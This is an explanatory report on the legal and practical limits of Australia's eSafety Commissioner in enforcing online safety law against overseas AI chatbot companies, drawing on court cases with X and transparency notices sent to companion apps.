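# What a Mid-Sized Country's Online Regulator Can Enforce Against Global AI Developers

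## The regulator, the companies and what it would mean to constrain them

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's national regulator for online safety. Australians use "eSafety" to mean both the commissioner and the office of about 240 staff. Its powers come mainly from the Online Safety Act 2021. Many of the services it regulates operate from other countries, and in recent years they have come to include AI chatbots. How far a regulator of this size can compel foreign AI companies depends partly on law and partly on money and engineering. Australia has more than a decade of experience regulating online safety to judge by.

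### The office

The office began in 2015 with a narrower job. In March, Parliament passed a law to protect children from cyberbullying, and the federal government appointed Alastair MacGibbon, an online safety expert, as the first Children's e-Safety Commissioner, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Govt Appoints Children's e-Safety Commissioner* (2015). In 2017 the government expanded the office's role to cover all Australians and changed its name to match. The Department of Infrastructure's *eSafety Commissioner* describes the office as the first government body in the world dedicated to keeping citizens safe online.

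The Online Safety Act took effect in January 2022 and gave eSafety two kinds of power. The first covers particular pieces of material, which eSafety deals with under four complaints schemes for abuse of an adult, bullying of a child, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted content. The second covers how a company runs its service. eSafety can demand reports on safety measures and enforce industry codes and standards, and since 10 December 2025 it has enforced a law that bars under-16s from holding accounts on many social media platforms. The second kind matters more for AI companies because a chatbot writes something new for each user, so there is often no single post to remove.

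The federal government appoints the Commissioner for terms of up to five years. Julie Inman Grant, a former executive at Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe, has held the post since 2017. In January 2022 the communications minister announced a second full term, to 2027, according to Brookes, in *eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant reappointed for another five years*. She is now on her way out, and McConvey (2026) reported in October, in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, that a committee could take over.

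The Commissioner's independence is limited. The founding law, the *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015*, kept the Commissioner free from direction by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator that houses the office, but let the minister give the Commissioner directions. ACMA still employs all of eSafety's staff except the Commissioner, and the government sets the budget each year.

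That budget is A$69.967 million for 2026–27, according to ACMA and eSafety's *Corporate plan 2026–27* (2026), or about A$2.50 for each person in the country. In 2023 the government raised the office's base funding from A$10.3 million a year to A$42.5 million, after an earlier budget had left it facing steep cuts, according to Information Age's *Govt quadruples funding for eSafety Commissioner*. The May 2026 budget reduced the office's funding by A$330,000, according to MLex's *Australia's privacy, online safety regulators see cuts in budget* (2026). The cut was less than half of one per cent, but it came as the office's duties were growing.

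Much of the money is already committed. The under-16 account law alone came with A$16.163 million for 2025–26, including funds for 40 staff, according to eSafety's *LOG 161 Document Set* (2026), released under freedom of information law. An organisation chart in eSafety's *LOG 174 Document Set* (2026) shows 239.77 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2025. About 65 work in education and communications, and about 40 are investigators who handle complaints. Most of the people who would take on a large AI company work in the industry compliance branch (19.6), an enforcement taskforce (13.85) and the legal team (13.8). These groups have about 47 posts, a fifth of the office, and also cover social media, games, messaging and pornography. The team behind transparency notices, which legally require companies to report on their safety measures, has 6.65 posts.

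eSafety also cannot impose a penalty for systemic failures on its own authority and has to prove its case in court. "We do not have a fine-issuing button," Inman Grant told senators in eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

### A standalone regulator in a mid-sized country

Australia belongs to no bloc that regulates technology on its members' behalf. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms for 27 countries and about 450 million people. A company that defies the Commission risks its business in all of those countries, while one that defies eSafety risks only its Australian business. eSafety issues its own notices and argues its cases in Australian courts, and if a foreign company ignores a ruling, other governments generally have no duty to collect the penalty.

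The office cooperates with its counterparts abroad. ACMA and eSafety explain that regulation can raise standards across borders when countries' rules align, but regulatory action can be less effective when they differ.

Australia is a mid-sized country, with about 28 million people (roughly one in 300 worldwide) and about 1.5 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. Its share of AI use is less certain. If people everywhere used AI equally, Australians would account for about 0.3 per cent of use, and if use followed income, about 1.5 per cent. Australia is rich, well connected and mostly English-speaking, so its share is more likely to be in the upper part of that range. One per cent is a reasonable but rough working estimate.

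eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79 per cent had used an AI assistant or an AI companion, meaning a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), which contains staff briefings for parliamentary hearings in May 2026, estimates that 8 per cent, or around 200,000 children, had used companions. The stakes look much lower for a developer than for Australia, because a developer that lost every Australian user would lose perhaps one customer in a hundred.

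### The companies

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Google's AI laboratory does much of its work in London. The strongest Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and they release many of their models for anyone to download. None of these companies is Australian. They decide overseas, mostly under American or Chinese law, what to train, how to test it and when to release it.

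eSafety knows some of them much better than others. Google and Meta also run search engines, video sites and social networks, and eSafety has required both to report every six months since July 2024 on how they deal with child sexual abuse on their services. xAI's chatbot reaches many people through X, the social network formerly named Twitter, which has fought eSafety in court for years. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older platform business through which a regulator might have come to know them.

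The AI companies that eSafety has questioned most closely are four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, none of which is a frontier developer. A result against one of them is weak evidence about OpenAI, since a small company may lack the lawyers to resist and may have less to lose by leaving the Australian market.

### Regulating a service and regulating a model

An AI model is a trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers that the developer sets during months of computation. An AI service is the product through which people use the model. When a teenager types a message into a companion app, the app may check the user's age, scan the message for signs of self-harm, add hidden instructions about the character to play, and send it all to a model. The model generates a reply, which the app may also scan before showing it. Every step except generating the reply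 is part of the service. The company can change those steps in an afternoon, and can do so for just one country.

One model can power thousands of services, and one service can use several models. For example, eSafety found that the companion apps Chub AI and Nomi did not monitor the inputs and outputs of all the text, image and video models they used. It also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when messages mentioned self-harm. A company could fix both failures without retraining any model.

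The Australian government draws much the same line in different words. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan of December 2025, separates "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how companies build and train them, from "downstream" harms, which people suffer when a system is used. The plan left downstream harms to existing regulators such as eSafety and set up an AI Safety Institute for upstream risks, to test models, share its findings and give advice.

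The distinction matters for enforcement because a service has users in Australia, a listing in the Australian version of an app store and often Australian payments, and a regulator can act on each of these. A training run has no comparable local connection. The developer does it once for the whole world, and by the time an Australian opens the app, the work that a model regulator would want to influence is finished.

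Regulating a service can still affect the model behind it, though. Some behaviour comes from training, and filters around the model catch it only part of the time. A law can require a service to be reasonably safe and let the company decide where to fix problems, and for some problems the cheapest reliable fix may be in the model. The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, covers AI chatbots but places its duty on services, so it can affect models only in this way.

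### From existing laws to promised standards

For years the Australian government dealt with AI through existing laws and voluntary guidance. The guidance included ethics principles in 2019, a safety standard in 2024 and advice on adoption in 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In 2025 the government also dropped a plan for a dedicated AI Act like the European Union's, Information Age reported. That December, the National AI Plan made this approach official and kept existing law as the foundation. Seven months later, on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards with the force of law, a new Office of AI in his department to draft them, and a bill in early 2027. Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs a centre on AI governance at the University of Sydney, was not surprised, telling Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't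 doing a lot".

The change was real but narrower than the word "standards" suggests. The firm commitments in the Prime Minister of Australia's media release on the plan, *AI in Australia's interests*, concern domestic matters. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full connection costs and use water efficiently, and no company could train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The release mentions safety requirements but doesn't specify them. Two of Albanese's aims were also in tension. He warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", but said in the same speech that the government was serious about attracting investment from frontier AI companies.

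Separately, on 20 July the government published five consumer safety priorities for how AI products treat their users, including a digital duty of care. In August Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine whether existing laws were adequate. In November the government proposed a separate regulator for frontier AI companies, which would be the first Australian body to focus mainly on the upstream side.

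### Four levels of constraint

"Constraining" a company can mean very different things, so it helps to sort outcomes into four levels by how far into the company the change goes. Each step up usually costs the company more. The levels do not measure how much good a change does. For example, a strict age check for Australians alone might protect more Australian children than a slight adjustment to a model worldwide.

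**At level 1, the company answers questions.** eSafety sent transparency notices to the four companion services and published its findings on 24 March 2026. None of the four had robust age checks, and Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety. Answering takes a company some legal time and may embarrass it, but the regulator relies heavily on the company's own account. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that Inman Grant has since argued that regulators need the technical means to examine platforms and AI systems independently.

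**Level 2: the company changes its local product.** After eSafety pressed social media platforms over the under-16 law, the age ratings of Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram rose from 13+ to 16+ in Apple's Australian app store. Users in other countries would not have noticed. In the most extreme case, Chub AI withdrew from Australia altogether on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was questioning it about protections for children. Full withdrawal belongs at this level because it changes what Australians can access but not the product itself. eSafety continued its questioning because it had no assurance that Chub AI would stay out of Australia.

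**At level 3, the company changes its product everywhere.** The most likely examples come from older platforms. In the reports that eSafety requires every six months, Discord said it had begun checking videos against digital fingerprints of known child abuse material, and Google had joined Take It Down, a global service that helps remove sexual images of children. eSafety recorded no regional limit on either step. By contrast, Skype added a safeguard for video calls only "in certain regions, including Australia", which puts it at level 2. It is unclear whether Australia caused the wider changes. eSafety counts them as progress under its notices, but European, British and American authorities were pressing the same companies about the same crimes, and companies seldom explain which authority prompted a change. A claim to have reached level 3 needs evidence that the regulator caused the change,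 as well as evidence of timing.

**Level 4: the company changes how it trains, tests or releases models.** A developer might retrain a model so that it refuses certain requests in every product built on it, or delay a release until it has run a test that a regulator asked for. The closest example in eSafety's dealings with companion services is a finding that Chub AI and Nomi had not red-teamed all the models behind their services, meaning they had not attacked each one to find its weaknesses. If either company had started testing every model before putting it into use because eSafety asked, that would be a modest case of level 4. The briefings for the May 2026 hearings record the gap but no fix by either company.

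## Making national law reach a company abroad

Before eSafety can question, fine or block a foreign company, Australian law has to apply to that company. Lawyers use the term extraterritorial reach when one country's law governs conduct or companies outside its borders. Applying the law this way takes four steps. Parliament has to write the law around services that people in Australia use, extend it to acts abroad, and put each service in a category with duties attached. eSafety then has to serve its notice on the right company. The first two steps took Parliament a few lines of the Online Safety Act. Categorising services and serving notices have caused more trouble, as has the question of how much of the world an Australian order can cover, which the Act leaves partly open.

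### A law built around users

Most of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* applies to services that people in Australia can access, even if the company has no staff, bank account or data centre there. The Act sorts websites, apps and platforms into three main categories, and a service falls outside all three only if nobody in Australia can access any of its material.

Hosting is an exception. eSafety's industry codes and standards, the detailed rules for each part of the online industry, cover a hosting company only for material it stores in Australia. If a chatbot for Australians runs on servers in Virginia, the hosting code doesn't cover those servers, but the rules for the chatbot still apply.

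The user test also limits the law's reach. eSafety's standard for messaging services covers a service "wherever it is provided from", but only to the extent that people in Australia use it. A company can put itself outside the Act by blocking all users in Australia, so it mattered whether Chub AI's withdrawal would last.

### Acts outside Australia

Courts usually presume that a parliament is legislating for its own territory, so a law meant to apply abroad has to make that plain. Section 23 does this in one sentence, which extends the Act to "acts, omissions, matters and things outside Australia". Paul Fletcher, then the communications minister, presented this as a main purpose of the law. He explained in *New powers to remove harmful online content beyond Australia* that the older scheme for illegal content had worked within Australia for more than 20 years and that the new Act would extend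 it overseas.

Under section 23 of Australia's Online Safety Act, a decision a company makes in San Francisco can breach Australian law. The section doesn't specify what the company must do to comply, or which users its duty covers. In 2024, the Federal Court refused to extend an interim injunction that eSafety had obtained requiring X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide.

### Which category a chatbot falls into

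A "social media service" is one whose sole or primary purpose is social interaction between users, who can link to each other and post material. A "relevant electronic service" lets users communicate with other users by email, text message, instant messaging or chat, or play online games with them. A "designated internet service" is roughly any service that lets people access material over the internet, from news sites to pornography sites, but its definition expressly excludes the other two categories.

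Under the Act, a "chat service" connects users with other users. Someone using ChatGPT is talking to software, so an ordinary chatbot is neither a messaging service nor a social network, and it falls into the residual category of designated internet services. The Australian Government's paper on the planned duty of care, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, likewise lists "many generative AI services (including chatbots and image generators)" in that category.

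A service's category depends on what it does, and companies change that often. Grok is a feature of a social network when people use it inside X, while the separate Grok app looks like a designated internet service. If a companion app let its users message one another, it could start to look like a messaging service. Designated internet services are a residual category that excludes messaging services, so the app might then fall under different rules even if its chatbot stayed the same.

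### X's challenge over categories

A service's category decides which code or standard applies to it, and companies will go to court over that category. In April 2022 eSafety asked industry groups to draft codes on the worst content, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. In June 2023 it registered the social media code, which X had helped to develop. It rejected the draft code for messaging and similar services and wrote its own standard, which took effect on 22 December 2024.

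An early draft of that standard left each service under whichever set of rules best matched its main function, but the final version dropped this test. eSafety explained in an internal email from May 2024 that it wanted to stop "forum shopping" between the standard and the social media code. Because people on X can send each other messages, eSafety told the company to follow the standard instead of the code. The platforms regarded the standard as more burdensome in some ways, and a breach could cost up to A$49.5 million.

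X sued in May 2025. It argued that the Act puts each service in only one of the three categories, and that both sides agreed X was a social media service. As a fallback, it asked the court to declare the whole standard invalid. eSafety replied that nothing in the Act makes the categories exclusive, and that a company should not be able to choose the rules it prefers.

On 12 August 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), Justice Elizabeth Raper ruled for X. She accepted that the Act nowhere describes the categories as exclusive, but found that its wording and structure pointed that way:

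- The definition of a social media service turns on its "sole or primary purpose". Parliament knew that Facebook and Instagram included messaging. If a messaging feature were enough to make a platform a messaging service too, the two categories would overlap enormously and the social media definition would do little work.
- The minister can set separate safety expectations for each category. eSafety conceded that two sets could in theory contradict each other. The Act has a rule for a conflict between a code and a standard, but none for a conflict between two standards or two codes.
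- Parliament meant industry to write the rules first, with eSafety imposing a standard only in limited circumstances. On eSafety's reading, it could impose a standard written for one part of the industry on companies that already had an approved code in another.

Raper also rejected the concern that companies could choose which rules apply to them, because a service's category is an objective question for a court.

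eSafety's loss was narrow. Raper declared only that the standard does not apply to X's social network. She did not decide whether the standard was invalid, so it still binds messaging services. The social media code still binds X. Raper also pointed to two lawful ways to get the result eSafety wanted. eSafety can impose a standard on social media companies if it finds their code deficient and they fail to fix it, and the minister can redefine the categories through rules.

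The ruling brings some certainty for chatbots, because each should have one category and one main set of rules. It also makes a mistake by eSafety more serious, because if the regulator relies on the wrong standard, the company can defeat the claim without anyone examining whether its product is safe.

The Digital Duty of Care Act, which covers chatbots among other services, should give companies less to gain from these disputes. The September 2026 draft, the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, placed a single duty on every "online service" in a list that included all three categories. The list also added services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another listed service. The draft would have repealed the existing codes and standards when the duty began, a year after the law received assent.

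A single duty applies to a company even if it proves that it belongs in a different category. Some disputes would remain because the draft kept extra rules for social media, but it also let the minister declare whether a service counted as social media under those rules.

### Serving the right company

A legal notice binds the company it names. Large technology companies operate through many legal entities, and the one that runs a service may have no Australian office. The Online Safety Act makes notices easier to deliver. eSafety can send a notice electronically without first getting the company's consent. If a company has designated a contact person and given eSafety the details, a notice to that person counts as a notice to the company. If a foreign company has no registered or principal office in Australia but has an agent there, eSafety can serve the agent.

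Each shortcut works only if a person is already in place to receive a notice. Under the government's safety expectations, companies should name a contact, but the Act makes those expectations unenforceable in court. Companies can also merge while a notice is pending. X spent years arguing that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, Inc., which had merged into it. eSafety Commissioner's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* records that X lost on every ground.

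AI complicates the problem because the company that supplies the model may not be the one that provides the service. When a start-up builds a companion app on a model from OpenAI or Google, the start-up provides the service. The Act says that a company does not become the provider merely by carrying internet traffic or processing payments, but it has no equivalent rule for a company that supplies the model. eSafety can safely serve a notice on the start-up, but serving one on the developer would invite a dispute about whether the developer provides the service. The September draft of the duty of care extended it to anyone "in a position to exercise day-to-day control" of a service, but a developer that only sells access to its model would often fall outside that description too.

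### Requiring a local representative

Some countries require foreign companies to appoint a local representative so that regulators have someone to address. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries based outside the bloc to name a legal representative in a member state, and authorities can hold that representative liable for breaches. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for foreign developers of general-purpose AI models, with an exception for some open-source models.

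South Korea is a closer comparison for Australia, because it is also a single country regulating alone. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic agent if it passes any one of several thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
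| Total annual revenue | 1 trillion won (about US$700 million) |
| Annual revenue from AI services | 10 billion won (about US$7 million) |
| Average daily users in Korea | 1 million |

The agent's main jobs are to file reports on safety measures for the most powerful models, to ask the science ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact" AI, and to help the company carry out the safety measures that high-impact systems require. If the agent breaks the law while doing these jobs, the law treats the company as having broken it. When the law took effect, Korean press reports named OpenAI and Google as having passed a threshold.

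The penalty for failing to appoint an agent is at most 30 million won, or about US$20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so as of December 2026 the rule is in force but has not really been tested. Korea's experience with its privacy law is more informative. That law already required large foreign companies to name a domestic agent, but lawmakers complained that some agents did little more than receive mail. In 2025 Korea tightened the law to require foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to use that subsidiary as their agent.

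A local representative gives a regulator an address, a person who must reply and a clear record that the company received the notice. Requiring one helps most with companies that have a business to protect in the country, and many of those would answer anyway. A company willing to ignore a foreign regulator's notices can also ignore the requirement to appoint a representative.

### The church stabbing video

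Even when the law clearly covers a company and the right entity has received the notice, a court may limit what the notice can require outside the country. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, in western Sydney, and an 11-second video of the attack spread on social media.

The next day eSafety sent X a removal notice listing the addresses of 65 posts that contained the video and requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material within 24 hours. The eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing* notes that Meta and Reddit entirely removed the posts eSafety had identified on their platforms. X agreed only to geoblock the 65 posts, which meant denying access to users with Australian IP addresses.

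eSafety argued that this was not enough. Many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another place and can make a person in Sydney appear to be in Singapore. Those users could still see the posts. Both sides accepted that only removing the posts for everyone, or hiding them from everyone, would stop all users in Australia from seeing them on X.

On 22 April Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted a temporary emergency injunction requiring X to hide the posts from all users worldwide. X's lawyer had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. Kennett extended the order while both sides prepared their arguments, but on 13 May he refused to extend it again.

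In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the judge agreed with eSafety on some points. He found no substantial reason to doubt that the notice was valid. He also agreed that "removed", as the Act defines it, means that nobody physically in Australia can see the material, even through a VPN. X's geoblocking therefore did not achieve removal in the full legal sense.

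eSafety lost on the meaning of "reasonable". Kennett had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts everywhere, as other platforms had, and doing so would not have broken American law. The legal test, though, was what the Act could reasonably require of X. That depended on cost, technical difficulty, the time available and the other interests affected, and the last of these decided the case.

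A worldwide order would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see on X, including people with no connection to Australia. Kennett held that this clashed with the "comity of nations", the principle that courts avoid reading a law in a way that intrudes on matters belonging to another country's government. Section 23 did not remove this conflict, because it extended the Act to what X did or failed to do overseas without expanding the steps that counted as reasonable. Parliament would have had to state clearly that eSafety had such a power.

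Kennett was also reluctant to make an order that nobody could enforce, and experts on American law for both sides agreed that a US court would not enforce this one. The video was also still available on other platforms, though harder to find there.

His ruling concerned only a temporary order, and eSafety dropped the case in June 2024, so no court decided the final question. The ruling remains the best guide to how an Australian court would treat a similar demand, but a single judge wrote it on an urgent application and noted that he had little time to research the law's history.

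Every version of the order eSafety sought would have applied to users worldwide. eSafety could instead have asked X to use better evidence of location than an IP address, such as a phone number, a payment card or the account's usual country. That would still have missed some people, but it would have raised a much weaker comity objection. This option is more promising against AI companies, since many chatbots require an account and paying users supply billing details.

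### A worldwide order in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada reached the opposite result in 2017, in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of using Equustek's trade secrets and selling Equustek's products as its own. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed 345 Datalink web pages from its results, only on google.ca, and Datalink moved its material to new pages. A British Columbia judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

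The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm, because Datalink sold mainly to buyers outside the country. Google had not shown that compliance would break any other country's law, and the majority left it free to return to the British Columbia court if it found such a conflict. The dissenting judges objected that the order was in effect permanent, that Google had done nothing wrong and that nobody had shown the order would work.

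Google took the dispute to a federal court in California instead. In November 2017 Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States under Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek did not defend the case. Google then asked the British Columbia court to cancel the worldwide order, but in 2018 the court refused, so the order still bound Google in Canada. The American ruling meant that US courts would not enforce the order, but it did not establish that obeying the order would break US law.

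The two courts applied comity differently. In Canada, Google had to prove an actual conflict with foreign law and could not. In Australia, X did not have to prove a conflict, because Kennett saw the intrusion on other countries' authority as the problem. The facts also differed, since most countries protect trade secrets in some form and Datalink's worldwide sales were the injury, while the bishop video was lawful to show in the United States and eSafety's concern was viewers in Australia. The source of the power mattered too. The Canadian judge used a court's broad discretion to grant injunctions, while eSafety had only the words of its statute.

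An Australian order to stop a chatbot from giving certain answers to users worldwide would resemble the bishop case much more than *Equustek*. An order to make the chatbot safe for users in Australia would largely avoid the comity problem, even if the developer found it simplest to change the product for everyone. Parliament could give eSafety explicit worldwide powers, but an American court could still refuse to enforce orders made under them.

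### How this step fails

Court cases give a misleading picture of how regulators fail to reach companies abroad, because they involve only companies that take part in the legal process. X argued openly and won twice on the scope of eSafety's powers. Such cases are slow. X's lawyers warned eSafety in December 2024 that they might sue over the messaging standard, and the ruling came 20 months later. The early sign that a regulator may lose in this way is a letter disputing the category or the notice, and a regulator that gets one can check whether another power would cover the same conduct with less legal risk.

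A company with no local business can simply not respond. eSafety may then have a valid notice, a covered service and even a good case, but nobody to argue against and nothing in Australia to collect from. The evidence left behind is an unanswered notice, which attracts much less attention than a judgment. To work out how often this happens, an outsider would need to know how many notices a regulator sends and how many get no reply, as well as its record in court.

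Geoblocking can look more effective than it is, because a company can truthfully report that it has blocked Australian IP addresses while some Australians still use the service through VPNs. The company's own figures will tend to count those people as foreign users, so the regulator needs other evidence, such as complaints from Australians, surveys or tests by its own staff.

Downloadable models create an enforcement gap that better legal drafting cannot easily close. eSafety may be able to act against a website that offers the file, but someone who already has the model can run it on their own computer without using the developer's services. A complaint about harmful output would then have no provider to name.

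## Getting information from AI companies

Once Australian law covers a company, eSafety can start by asking for information that only the company has, such as which models produce a chatbot's replies, how many people work on safety and whether anyone tested the product before release. Its strongest tool for this is the transparency notice. eSafety has sent these notices to four AI companion services, but the hardest test of the power was a court dispute of almost three years with X over one notice.

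### How a transparency notice works

The notices rest on the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the communications minister sets for social media, messaging services and other websites and apps. The expectations include taking reasonable steps to make a service safe, giving users a clear way to complain and keeping children away from pornography. Courts cannot enforce the expectations, but they can penalise a company that fails to report on them. A company can therefore fall short of an expectation without breaking the law, as long as it admits this when eSafety asks.

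The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) lets eSafety demand either a single report or a series of periodic ones. A report must cover between six months and two years, and the company gets at least 28 days to write it. eSafety decides the form of the report, so in practice a notice is a long questionnaire. Before sending a notice, eSafety must consider matters such as recent complaints about the service and gaps in the company's safety practices. The company must answer as far as it can, and it can't refuse on the grounds that an answer would incriminate it.

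If a company doesn't comply, eSafety can issue a formal warning or publish a statement naming the company. It can also issue an infringement notice, a fine that the company can pay to avoid court. If the company refuses to pay, eSafety has to sue for a civil penalty. The Act sets the maximum at 500 penalty units, the units Australian laws use to set fines, or five times that for a company. The maximum for a company was A$687,500 in early 2023 and A$825,000 by 2025.

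eSafety publishes a summary of the answers and leaves out details that could endanger the public. It also has a milder option, described in eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*: an information request, which a company should answer within 30 days. A company that ignores one faces a published statement but no fine.

According to staff briefings for the May 2026 parliamentary hearings, eSafety had sent 35 notices since early 2022, 27 of them one-off and eight periodic. It had taken formal action over four, sent to X, Google and the messaging app Telegram. Google got a warning for inadequate answers. Telegram replied 160 days late and did not pay an infringement notice for A$957,780. It went to court, arguing that eSafety had addressed its notice to the wrong company in the group, and then dropped the case.

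About nine in ten notices therefore led to no formal action. But eSafety chooses the recipients and has mostly chosen large companies with a reputation and a business to protect in Australia, so the record is a poor guide to how a small AI start-up overseas would respond.

### X's fight over one notice

On 22 February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter, Inc. a notice with 31 questions about child sexual abuse material on its platform, with answers due on 29 March. On 15 March Twitter merged into X Corp., another company controlled by Elon Musk. X sent a report on the due date but skipped parts of three questions and answered parts of 11 others incompletely. eSafety listed the gaps in a letter on 6 April, and X filled them on 5 May, 37 days after the deadline.

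The dispute that followed was over the fine, because eSafety already had the missing information. On 3 October 2023 eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of the 37 days. X did not pay and asked the Federal Court to review the notice. In December eSafety announced that it was suing for a penalty, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Court issued ruling dismissing X Corp's appeal challenging an infringement notice*.

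X argued that the notice lapsed when the company it named merged. Its barrister, Bret Walker, told the appeal judges that Twitter, Inc. "ceased to exist" at that point, The Nightly reported in *Elon Musk's X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. On that view, X Corp. had no obligation to eSafety unless it received its own notice.

Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected the argument on 4 October 2024. Under the law of Nevada, where X Corp. is incorporated, the company that survives a merger takes on all the liabilities of the company that disappears. Wheelahan held that these included regulatory obligations, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses court challenge over eSafety Commissioner's child abuse*. eSafety (2024) had feared that a win for X would let foreign companies escape Australian obligations by merging with each other. The Full Federal Court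 dismissed X's appeal on 31 July 2025.

X then admitted the breach and agreed on a penalty with eSafety. Wheelahan approved it on 21 May 2026 in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). He gave X 45 days to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs in three related cases. The penalty was about 95 per cent of the maximum. Wheelahan wanted it to deter a company of X's size and not be "simply a cost of doing business". He also accepted some reasons for a penalty below the maximum: the breach was brief, it was Twitter's first one-off notice under the Act, and answering took significant time and resources.

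The penalty per day depends on which delay one counts:

| Period | Days | Penalty per day |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to complete answer (29 March to 5 May 2023) | 37 | A$17,568 |
| Deadline to court penalty (29 March 2023 to 21 May 2026) | 1,149 | A$566 |
| Notice to court penalty (22 February 2023 to 21 May 2026) | 1,184 | A$549 |

The top row is the fairest measure of the punishment, since X was in breach for only 37 days. The other two rows better show what a company risks by fighting. X's penalty was A$39,500 more than the infringement notice it had refused to pay, and inflation since 2023 would have cancelled out most or all of that difference. Fighting mainly cost X its own legal bills and the A$100,000 in costs, but it also let X delay paying for more than two and a half years.

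The case also casts doubt on eSafety's October 2025 warning that the companion services could face penalties of up to A$825,000 per day. Both sides agreed, and the judge accepted, that the maximum for X's whole 37-day breach was A$687,500. Applied to each day, that maximum would have totalled about A$25.4 million. Since nobody argued the point, another court could still count each day separately, but companies can now cite this case as a precedent.

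eSafety did gain something lasting from the case. A company that merges while a notice is pending now knows that it will have to answer, and the next such dispute should be shorter. The case reveals much less about a company that refuses to answer at all, because X had supplied the missing answers five months before eSafety tried to fine it.

X had more success against another notice, which asked, among other things, what stopped its chatbot Grok from producing pro-terror material. X challenged the notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal. According to eSafety, the Tribunal found that the regulator may ask questions but must frame them by reference to the expectations. The Tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety. A company can therefore delay an inquiry into a frontier model by disputing the wording of the questions.

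### The four companion services

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Character.AI was by far the largest of the four, with nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia that June. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, 5 per cent had used Character.AI at some point, 1 per cent had used Chai, and less than 0.5 per cent had used either Chub AI or Nomi.

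Far more children use general assistants such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not get a notice. According to its briefing, eSafety weighs Australian usage, how much safety information is already public, and whether a company needs to learn about Australian rules. It also limits each round to about four companies, because more would slow its reviews. The next round, in April 2026, went to the gaming services Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam.

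Besides asking about age checks, the companion notices required companies to list the models behind their services and report whether they had built each one, how they screened training data, whether they tested for safety failures and how they filtered messages and replies. Most of the answers covered July to September 2025. The Act as passed in 2021 requires a report to cover at least six months, and eSafety gave no reason in its published findings for using a shorter period.

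All four companies answered, even Chub AI, which had already left Australia. The full report, eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), came out 159 days after the notices. Some of the answers would have been hard to get any other way:

- Nomi had seven staff in total, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety. Character.AI had 37, including 11 contract moderators.
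- In three months Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports worldwide about child sexual abuse material and 642 about self-harm.
- When users repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material, Nomi suspended them for seven days. eSafety considered this inadequate.
- Before Chub AI left Australia, users searching for some companions saw the message "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN".

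Chub AI's message shows why a regulator needs to ask how a restriction works as well as whether one exists. On paper, the company was restricting content in Australia, but it was also telling Australians how to get around the restriction.

### What the companies changed

The companies reported several changes, mostly after receiving the notices. eSafety treats data in its report as global unless it states otherwise, but it did not specify where several of the changes applied.

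| Company | Reported change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks | Australian users, early 2026 |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Australia in early 2026, as part of a platform-wide change |
| Chai | No free access to chat | Australia |
| Chai | New system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm or child abuse | No regional limit stated |
| Nomi | Hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm | Every Nomi companion |
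| Nomi | Promise of further age checks | Not stated |
| Chub AI | Block on all users | Australia |

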